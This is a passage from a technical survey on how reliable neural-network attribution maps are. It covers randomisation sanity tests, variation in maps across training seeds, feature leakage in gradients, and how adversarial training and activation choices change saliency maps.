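SSIM has the opposite bias, because it favours noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to one of its factors,

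(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would therefore pass almost perfectly. A noisy gradient has the same advantage over a smoother map.

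### What a random network should highlight

Randomising the later layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the early layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the later layers can't respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map must give the grass a low score before and after randomisation. Large activations tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. If the random weights give the more active group a positive total contribution, the chance that the less active group contributes more is about 3% at most. In ResNet-34, skip connections carried so much information past a randomised layer that the logits before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated.

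Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps, but that it should not be used to rank methods that pass. They also blurred the regions each method scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did better on this measure than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. This is weak evidence that those maps explain the class, because blurring the outline of the only object in a picture would disturb almost any prediction.

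Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task also biases the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the maps for a random network and a trained one may both rightly highlight it. In that case, we can't tell from the maps' similarity whether the method depends on the model.

They designed tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and one network had to identify the digit and another the added shape. A third task paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation marked the relevant object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. Based on these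 tests, they see no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, which fits the finding of Nie and colleagues that trained convolutional layers filter the image. A network trained to identify shapes can learn to filter out digits early on. But these experiments compare networks trained for different tasks, so they do not show that the method can explain why one network chose "cat" over "dog". The experiments that switched classes within a network suggest that it can't.

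*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for why the maps from guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule barely depend on the model. All three methods remove negative terms, which turns the backward signal towards each layer's activations and finally towards the image. Random weights do not disrupt this process, but the maps lost much of their content when Zheng et al. set most of the weights in the later layers to zero.

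Zheng and colleagues also doubt that large activations cause the insensitivity. Signals sent back from the weakest 10% of active units in a late layer gave nearly the same map as signals from the strongest 10%. They suggest reading such maps as showing which input information reaches the decision, rather than as scores for what each pixel contributed. This reading is more defensible, but most users want an attribution map to provide those scores.

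### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduced a revised weight test called Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test). It averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it, and randomises the network from the input upwards so that early features do not survive. Averaging made the gradient's maps before and after randomisation more similar, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise that this averaging can remove explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

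Efficient MPRT does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The entropy comes from a histogram of the scores. If 90% of the pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation splits them evenly between the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69, and the test score is about 1.1. A map that never changes gets a test score of 0.

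However, a histogram doesn't show where the scores are. A map that moved from the dog to the sofa without changing its mix of high and low scores would also get 0. Guided backpropagation could even get a positive score for copying the image, since it recovered every detail of the image with a VGG-16 that had random weights, and mostly outlines with a trained one.

Whether a method passes a randomization test can depend on how the similarity between maps is measured. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that writes the network as a difference of two convex functions. After the last three layers of VGG-16 were given random weights, the new maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only about 0.45 to 0.56. SplitLRP would therefore fail the test under rank correlation but might pass under SSIM.

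*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the same idea to language models. It examined sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Software described each feature in words and scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The scores for trained and random models were much closer to each other than to those of a control designed to perform at chance. A good description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it in training.

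Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report at least one randomisation test and not base strong claims about a model solely on a method that is largely insensitive to the model's weights. Passing such a test is much less informative than failing it, since pure noise can pass.

A clean appearance is not evidence that a map is faithful to the network. Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network and no training data, yet its output closely resembles guided backpropagation maps. A photograph of a dog already contains the dog's outline, so a map can show that outline clearly without containing any information about why the network answered "dog".

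## How maps change when the same network is retrained

A map should change when a network's weights are randomized. But someone who wants to learn about the data also needs the map to stay much the same when the network is retrained with a different seed. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, while the architecture, data and method stay the same.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much attribution maps depend on the random seed used in training. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, then computed a map of the same image from each copy. The copies were about equally accurate, at 87.4% to 89.1% on validation images.

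### Signal and noise across 30 networks

For every pixel, let μ be the average score over the networks and σ the standard deviation. The signal-to-noise ratio compares their sizes over the whole image:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where ‖μ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Suppose two networks give two pixels the scores (3, 2) and (1, −2). The average map is (2, 0) and the standard deviations are (1, 2), so the ratio is 2/√5, or about 0.89. A ratio below 1 means that the part of the map that depends on the seed is larger than the part the networks share. Even 30 unrelated maps would score about 1/√30 = 0.18, because random scores do not cancel completely.

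The table shows the average ratios on Imagenette for three architectures:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
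| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

For the gradient of ResNet18, the noise is 70% larger than the signal. If the seed-dependent parts of two maps are unrelated, the cosine similarity between the maps is roughly SNR²/(1 + SNR²). That gives 0.26 for the gradient, 0.33 for Integrated Gradients and 0.13 for SHAP. Woerl and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients, but this did not improve on Integrated Gradients alone. SmoothGrad averages over nearby inputs, which removes fluctuations within one network but leaves the differences between networks.

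Only Grad-CAM had ratios above 1. It weights each feature map of a chosen layer by the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to that feature map, adds up the results and usually keeps only the positive values. Its ratios are higher partly because its maps are coarse. In the top layer of ResNet18, a 128 × 128 image has shrunk to a 4 × 4 grid, so the map has only 16 separate scores. Maps without negative scores also can't cancel each other out. If every score were a random number between 0 and 1, the ratio would be about 1.7 even though the networks' maps were unrelated.

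The differences were visible. In one case, a single network's gradient map of a golf ball had almost no overlap with the average map. Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand, so the examples don't show what is typical. Images that the networks classified well did not have higher ratios than other images.

### Depth, width and the order of the data

To find out which networks vary most, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST for each combination of settings. The ratio rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of filters, as it would if wider networks averaged over more routes. It fell with each added layer, and adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it most.

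The most consistent maps came from networks so simple that their training has no separate local optima. Maps from deeper linear networks varied more, even though these networks have no ReLUs. The ReLU's kink is probably not the main cause of the variation, because the VGG19 networks in the table used a smooth activation function and their maps varied about as much as those from the other networks. Depth doesn't affect all methods in the same way. On Imagenette, top-layer Grad-CAM maps were more consistent for ResNet101 than for the shallower ResNet18.

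In a separate comparison, giving all networks the same initial weights instead of different ones raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830. If the maps are equally large on average in both cases, the initial weights account for just 12% of the noise variance. The rest would come from random choices during training, mainly the order of the images, so "initialization noise" is a slightly misleading name for the whole effect.

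Reynolds and Pan trained ten networks to predict height from genetic variants, varying only the seed that shuffled the participants during training. They measured each variant's importance by the average size of its score over about 33,000 people. Even with this averaging, the standard deviation between networks was typically 40–50% of the average.

### Heartbeats, credit and genes

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, trained 90 networks on heartbeat recordings, with ten seeds for each of nine diagnoses. The networks separated patients with and without each diagnosis well, with an average AUROC above 0.95 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But for most of the 12 attribution methods, maps of the same heartbeat from networks with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65.

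SmoothGrad was the most consistent method, at 0.82. Some of that consistency may have little to do with what the networks learned, because SmoothGrad's maps also kept some correlation with the originals after Arends and colleagues randomised all the weights. Grad-CAM's consistency varied more than any other method's, so its good result on photographs doesn't carry over to every kind of data.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 500 networks on each of five datasets of tables and compared their saliency maps. They also tested the effect of removing a single training example. The table gives the average rank correlation between maps:

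| Dataset | Same network, different inputs | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one training example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Adult (income) | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Seizure | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The first column is useful for comparison. In the seizure data, two networks' maps of the same input were hardly more alike than one network's maps of different inputs, although the networks were about 98% accurate. For German Credit, two networks agreed on little more than one of the five most important features. That dataset has only 800 examples, and leaving one out changed the map considerably.

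When attribution maps change between runs, a biologist can end up choosing different molecules to study next. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) found that a molecule with a high SHAP score in one run could rank below the median in another.

However, some rankings are fairly stable. In *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), a gene's position in the Integrated Gradients ranking typically varied by about 10 percentile points between seeds, compared with 28 for unrelated rankings. Results also tend to be more stable when features are grouped into families. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan delivery routes. The most important stop was the same across two seeds only about half the time, but the most important family of features was the same 63–99% of the time, depending on the network. Part of this increase arises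 because there are fewer families than stops, which makes chance agreement more likely.

### Fine-tuned and large language models

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so different runs have much more in common than networks trained from scratch. *The Attribution Impossibility* fine-tuned the language model DistilBERT on film reviews with five seeds and ranked words by how much attention they received. The rankings correlated at 0.956 on average, but the runs still disagreed about which word ranked higher in 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, including "not" and "bad". Training for three passes through the data instead of one left that percentage unchanged.

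This is only indirect evidence about attribution maps, because the attention a word receives does not measure its effect on the output. The answers can also change. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found significant variation in fine-tuned models' predictions for individual test items. If two models give different answers, their maps should differ too.

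With large models, researchers often retrain the tool that explains the model rather than the model itself. For example, a sparse autoencoder finds different features depending on its own random seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of the features recur when only this seed changes, although frequent and clear features tend to be stable. The language model is the same each time, so this variation comes from the method.

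### Equally good networks can use different features

Maps that differ between retrained networks can all be faithful. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then give the same output for every real input. At (1, 1), their gradient × input maps are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and each map is faithful to its own model.

The features need not be exact copies. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, replacing x₁ + x₂ with 2x₁ changes the output by x₁ − x₂, which has a variance of 2(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.98, that is 0.04, while the original output has a variance of 2(1 + ρ) = 3.96. A change with about 1% of the output's variance is enough to move all of x₂'s score to x₁.

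Many different models can be equally good, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) traces the term to Leo Breiman. One image network might recognise dogs mainly by their ears and another mainly by their snouts. Faithful maps of the two should differ, and a reader who concludes from the first map that only ears distinguish dogs in the data would be mistaken.

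Some tests of attribution methods don't detect such differences. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that a test based on the order and signs of the scores can give the best score to the same map for two linear models, even if one relies far more heavily on its first feature than the other does.

Networks that agree on every label can differ even more. Black and colleagues prove that such networks can have completely different gradients almost everywhere. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when x is positive and "no" when x is negative. A function that equals sin x + 2 on the positive side and sin x − 2 on the negative side, with a steep connection at the boundary, gives the same answers, but its slope is cos x nearly everywhere. Any other bounded function with reasonably smooth pieces would work in place of the sine. Ordinary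 training constrains a network more than this, because it rewards good probabilities as well as correct labels.

Some of the variation comes from the stray slopes that training leaves unconstrained in one-hot DNA, rather than from a different use of real features. These slopes change with the seed but don't affect the output for any real sequence. Methods such as SHAP also add random sampling error, but this seems to account for less of the variation. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five seeds for the model with five for the explanation method, and found that changing the model's seed altered the scores much more.

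*The Attribution Impossibility* made a similar comparison with 20 small networks that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements. For 87% of feature pairs, retraining changed which feature SHAP ranked higher in more than a tenth of cases. Repeating SHAP on one network with different samples changed the order that often for 11% of pairs. The 87% figure probably overstates the effect of retraining alone, because the split between training and test data also changed. In a check with tree-based models, keeping the data fixed reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

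### Why correlated features have no single ranking

If retraining changes the order of the features, one might look for a single ranking that holds for all good networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that such a ranking cannot meet three conditions at once when good networks order two correlated features differently:

- Faithful: if a network gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
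- Stable: the ranking is the same for every network.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

Suppose one good network scores feature j above feature k, and another scores k above j. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and stability requires the same order for both networks. Either order contradicts the scores of one network, so a complete ranking cannot be both stable and faithful.

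The result depends mainly on the premise that both kinds of network exist. The paper argues that they do whenever the data and the training procedure treat two correlated features alike. Each order should then appear in half of the trained networks, so any fixed order is wrong for the other half. This result concerns disagreement between networks, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what can be inferred from a score about one network.

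Two correlated features can keep the same order of importance across retrained models if one is clearly more important than the other. Among 50 tree-based models of the breast tumour data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons. Two other features had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order differed in only 2%. Still, in 52 of 77 public datasets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the retrained tree-based models.

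Under the theorem, a user can either keep one network's complete ranking and accept that another seed may reverse it, or average over networks and accept ties. For five interchangeable features, a single network gives one of 120 possible orders, while averaging over more networks brings the five scores closer to equal. Averaging discards information about the individual network, but retraining would have changed that information anyway.

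### Averaging maps over networks

Averaging the maps of n independently trained networks keeps the part they share. The random part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows by a factor of √n:

SNR of the average = √n · SNR of one map

Averaging maps over 30 networks improves the ratio by a factor of about 5.5, and averaging over 50 improves it by about 7. For the gradient of ResNet18, 30 networks raise the ratio from 0.589 to about 3.2. Two such averages, from separate sets of 30 networks, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91, compared with 0.26 for maps from two single networks. Doubling the ratio from 3.2 would take 120 networks.

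The main cost is training, since every network must start from its own seed, and each explanation then needs n maps. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a formula for how many models are needed to rank two features with a 5% chance of error:

n ≈ 2.71 · (s/Δ)²

Here Δ is the average difference between the two scores, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across models. The formula gives about 11 models if Δ is half of s. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, Δ was only 0.15 of s, so the formula gives about 120. Averages of 25 models still disagreed 29.8% of the time. Averages of 50 never disagreed, but the experiment had only 50 models in total, so these averages may have contained the same models.

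For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the average map is also an exact map of a real function because, as with SmoothGrad, averaging the gradients gives the gradient of the average output:

(1/n) · Σₖ ∇fₖ(x) = ∇[(1/n) · Σₖ fₖ(x)]

If a hospital makes its predictions by averaging the logits of 30 networks, the average of their maps is faithful to that system. If it uses only one of the networks, the average can be wrong about that network, so a doctor who asks why it flagged a scan needs the network's own map, however unusual. The average is the right map for a biologist who wants to know which letters in a sequence networks trained on these data tend to respond to.

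Averaging scores over retrained networks can hide the fact that the networks use different features. If half the networks give two features the scores (2, 0) and the other half give (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), as it would be if every network used both features equally. The standard deviation of each feature's score is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it distinguishes them. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes methods that report the range or distribution of each feature's importance over all good models, and others that sort the models into groups.

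Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the networks share. In the brain recording example, every well-trained network would subtract the heartbeat channel, so that channel would keep its score of −5 in the average. If 30 networks learn to rely on the same watermark, the average map will show the watermark more clearly than any single map. The same is true of patterns that the method adds for every network, such as the outlines that guided backpropagation copies from the image.

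## How the learned representation makes maps noisy

Training a network with a new random seed changes its maps, even with the same design and training method. Changing the design or training method changes the maps more systematically, because both affect how the network stores the patterns it learns.

### Whole motifs and scattered parts

A convolutional network reads DNA with filters, small grids of weights that slide along the sequence and respond where the letters match. In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) tested whether each first-layer filter learns one motif. They planted one to five motifs from a set of 12 proteins in each of 25,000 random 200-letter sequences, then trained networks to predict which proteins' motifs were present. Each network had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters wide, which left room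 for a whole motif.

What the filters learned depended mainly on the max-pooling after the first layer. A wider pooling window passes on less information about where the match was:

| Window after the first layer | AUROC | Filters matching a planted motif | Filters matching any motif in a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter (no pooling) | 0.972 | 0.7% | 24% |
| 2 letters | 0.966 | 0.7% | 24% |
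| 4 letters | 0.955 | 13% | 45% |
| 10 letters | 0.964 | 97% | 99% |
| 25 letters | 0.973 | 98% | 99% |
| 100 letters | 0.958 | 88% | 89% |

Suppose one first-layer filter detects GTG and another detects CAC. With a window of three letters, the second layer receives the order of the two parts, so it can distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC. With a window of 20, it receives only the information that both parts are nearby. A network with small windows can therefore assemble motifs in later layers, and training stops improving the first-layer filters once the predictions are right. With large windows, the network keeps making errors until those filters contain whole motifs.

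The network without pooling assembled whole motifs in its second layer, where 85% of the filters matched a planted motif. When Koo and Eddy added another convolutional layer before the pooling, the whole motifs appeared in the third layer instead.

The last column shows why checking filters against a list of known motifs can be misleading. About a quarter of the filters in the first two networks matched a motif in the database, but almost none of those motifs were in the data.

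Scattered parts may also make attribution maps noisier. A three-letter pattern appears by chance about three times in 200 random letters, while a six-letter pattern appears in only about one in 21 such sequences. Each chance match lets background letters affect the output. Unless later layers fully cancel this effect, the background letters get scores, which would be representation noise.

When each filter learns a whole motif, the number of filters limits how many patterns the network can detect. On real binding data, the network without pooling had an AUROC of 0.918, and the network with 25-letter pooling windows had 0.903. Increasing the number of filters in the network with pooling from 30 to 120 raised its AUROC to 0.920.

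### An exponential first layer

Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, found a way to get whole-motif filters without large windows. They replaced the ReLU in the first layer with the exponential function, e^z, and kept ReLUs in the later layers. Here z is the strength of a filter's match:

| Match z | ReLU output | ReLU slope | Exponential output and slope |
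|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 (weak, background) | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 6 (strong, motif) | 6 | 1 | 403 |

The strong match produces six times the output of the weak one with a ReLU, and about 150 times with the exponential. The exponential can also amplify background that the first-layer filters let through, and the later layers are poorly suited to removing it. Koo and Ploenzke therefore expected training to succeed only if the filters suppressed background before it reached the exponential. Their measurements fit this explanation. Exponential units mostly had low outputs at the start of training, and training then raised a few of them to as much as about 400.

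The activation function's slope affects the attribution map because it multiplies the gradient. A ReLU gives a weak background match the same slope as a strong motif match. In the example, the exponential gives the background match less than 1% of the motif match's slope. This smaller slope is accurate, because with the exponential, changing a background letter has less effect on the output.

The first test again used synthetic sequences with motifs from 12 proteins. With the exponential activation function, 95% of the first-layer filters matched planted motifs in a network with four convolutional layers, and 94% did in a shallower network with small pooling windows. With most other activation functions, the filters in these two networks had no significant matches.

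Steepness alone does not explain the result, because a ReLU with a slope of 400 did not produce motifs. Koo and Ploenzke did get motifs from sigmoid, tanh and ReLU functions by shifting and rescaling the functions to resemble the exponential for inputs between −4 and 4. Making the exponential resemble a ReLU had the opposite effect. They suspect that the important combination is a threshold away from zero and a sharp rise above it.

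To test the maps, they created 20,000 sequences for a harder task. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs from a set of five proteins, and negative sequences contained motifs from a pool that also included 100 others. They trained a shallow network, which tended to learn whole motifs, and a deep one, which tended to learn parts of motifs. The exponential gave the best maps for both, judged by whether letters in planted motifs scored higher than other letters.

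The improvement held for saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, in silico mutagenesis and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several references. In silico mutagenesis was the most reliable, followed by DeepSHAP. Because in silico mutagenesis uses only predictions, its improvement shows that the exponential changed the network's predictions as well as its gradients.

Koo and Ploenzke then trained networks to predict which stretches of DNA are accessible in 164 cell types. The ReLU and exponential versions performed about equally well, with areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.486 and 0.489, where 1 is perfect. But the share of filters that matched a known motif was 0.617 in the exponential version, compared with 0.370 in the ReLU version, and the exponential version's saliency maps looked less noisy. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic results, because these sequences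 have no planted motifs to check against.

### Accurate networks with poor maps

In the harder synthetic task, the deep network with sigmoid activations classified sequences well compared with the shallow one, but its maps were much worse at locating the motifs. In *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021) found the same mismatch when they varied the regularisation, the techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data. Networks that made better predictions on new synthetic sequences did not necessarily produce better saliency maps, though there was no clear trade-off either. Well-tuned conventional regularisation gave similar results to manifold mixup, a more complicated technique.

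*Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks* (McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues, 2023) reports the same mismatch for brain scans. Models with similar accuracy had maps of widely varying quality, on both synthetic and real scans. The models for real scans were trained to identify the task a person was performing from their brain activity. In the synthetic scans, some active regions belonged to one class, some to two and some to all three, so a good map should give most weight to the first kind and none to the last. Some linear models gave good maps for the synthetic scans, but non-linear networks did better on the real ones.

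An attribution map depends on how a network's outputs would change if the examples were different. A test score does not measure this, because it depends only on the outputs for the test examples, so the most accurate of several networks can have a poor map. Labelson and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to interpret a network need another criterion for selecting it.

### Feature leakage

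Even a network that has learned its task perfectly can have a misleading gradient. In an example based on Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, each input has ten features. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which determines the class, and the other nine are 0. The function

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every input correctly. If the signal is in x₃, the gradient is still 1 for all five features. It marks the four places where the signal could have been as strongly as the place where it is. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have this kind of gradient when its classes are separated by the largest possible margin, and networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way in their experiments.

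The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here, because a signal in x₁ would change the output. It misleads only a reader who takes it to show which features led to this prediction. Gradient × input solves the problem in this example because the other four features are 0, but it would not if they contained something irrelevant.

To test this in images, Shah and colleagues created BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same uninformative pattern of lines. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients highlighted only the digit, as the leakage explanation predicts.

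For ordinary photographs there is no known answer, so Shah and colleagues designed a test called DiffROAR. It keeps only the top-ranked k% of the pixels in every image, trains a new network on the result, and does the same with the bottom-ranked k%:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking should score about 0. The gradients of simple networks scored above 0 on photographs of house numbers, but about 0 on Fashion-MNIST. For ordinary residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the scores were negative when k was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients carried less usable information about the class than those with the smallest.

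Networks with adversarial training, which makes them resistant to small harmful changes to the input, scored consistently above 0. On the house numbers, they beat ordinary networks by roughly 10–30 percentage points at k = 10%. Some of this advantage could come from the shape of the kept region, because a map that traces the object's outline can reveal the class even without the pixel values. The BlockMNIST results don't have this weakness, and they also show the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighting only the digit.

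### Why adversarial training gives cleaner maps

For each training image, adversarial training searches for the small change δ that increases the loss most, and then trains the network on the altered image. The usual limit, ε, applies to each pixel separately:

minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

In the ten-feature example, let ε be 0.35. An attacker can lower all five relevant features by 0.35, which lowers f from 1 to −0.75 and reverses the answer. One solution is to ignore small values:

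g(x) = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)], summed over the first five features

If x₃ is 1, g is 0.5. The same attack lowers g only to 0.15, so the answer stays right. The gradient of g is 1 for x₃ and 0 for every other feature, so the leakage is gone. When Shah and colleagues trained networks to resist attacks of this size, the networks' gradients also clearly marked the feature with the signal.

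Adversarial training also favours sparse gradients, in which many values are zero. If the gradient of the loss is (3, −1, 0.5) and ε is 0.01, the worst attack moves each feature by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss, for a total increase of about 0.01 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.045. To resist small attacks, the network must therefore keep the sum of the absolute derivatives low. This sum is the L1 norm of the gradient, and keeping it low favours sparsity.

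Suppose x₁ = s and x₂ = 0.8s, so both features carry the same signal, and a linear model must output s. Minimising the sum of the squared weights gives weights of about 0.61 and 0.49. Minimising the sum of their absolute values gives 1 and 0. Both maps are faithful, but the sparse one doesn't show that x₂ also carries the signal.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. As the amount of data and the number of units grow, and ε and the weight penalty shrink at suitable rates, the solutions approach a classifier that has the lowest combined value of average L1 gradient norm and complexity among the most accurate classifiers. The proof uses a training objective that matches adversarial training exactly only for some losses. The result also implies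 sparsity only when the attack is limited separately at each pixel. The BlockMNIST networks were trained against attacks limited in overall size instead, so sparsity cannot be the whole reason for their cleaner maps.

Another explanation is that ordinary training leaves some stray slopes unconstrained. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial training brings gradients closer to the image manifold, the set of realistic images. Adversarially altered images fall outside this set, so training on them penalises slopes that the original images leave unconstrained.

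Like adversarial training, randomised smoothing makes networks resistant to attack, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that it also produces gradients that match what people see. However, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that such claims rest mostly on looking at pictures.

### Does the network use patterns people cannot see?

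*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) observed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. But a map that looks like noise may still be right. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel i has a fixed sign pᵢ, either 1 or −1, in no visible order. The class y is also 1 or −1, and

xᵢ = 0.01 · y · pᵢ + random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2

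The signal in each pixel is a twentieth of the noise, too weak for a person to see. But the network can compute the sum f(x) = Σ pᵢxᵢ, in which the signal is 100y and the noise has a standard deviation of only 20, so it makes about three errors in ten million images. The gradient is the list of signs pᵢ, which looks like static even though it describes this accurate classifier exactly.

This pattern is also fragile, because changing every pixel by 0.02 can shift the output by 200 and reverse the class. Adversarial training would therefore stop the network from relying on it. Researchers call such patterns useful non-robust features. According to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), they generally look like noise to people, and small attacks easily change the saliency map of an ordinary network on medical images. On this view, adversarial training makes the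 map less noisy by removing real information from the network.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, which fits this view, although resisting attacks may simply be a harder task. Accuracy also doesn't seem to require noisy gradients. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found that training against even very weak attacks gives visually meaningful gradients, with accuracy comparable to ordinary training. Ordinary networks may still use invisible patterns, since equally accurate networks can rely on different features.

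The negative DiffROAR scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that the strongest gradients mark useful patterns, because a new network should then have been able to learn from the top pixels. But the test cannot rule the idea out, since a pattern spread over thousands of pixels may become useless when most of them are missing. Some of the noise in ordinary maps is probably evidence that the network uses, and some reflects leakage or stray slopes.

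### Combining adversarial training with smoothing

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi tested a further change to the network in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026). After the first block of layers, they blurred each feature map, mixed the blurred maps with a learned layer, and added the result to the original maps. Unlike SmoothGrad, this step blurs patterns inside the network and is part of the network during training.

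The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the blur. Sparsity is the Gini index of the gradient map, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. Instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits, so lower is better. Faithfulness measures how well the map finds pixels whose removal changes the prediction, so higher is better.

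| Dataset and training | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity | Instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with blur | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blur | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
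| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial with blur | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

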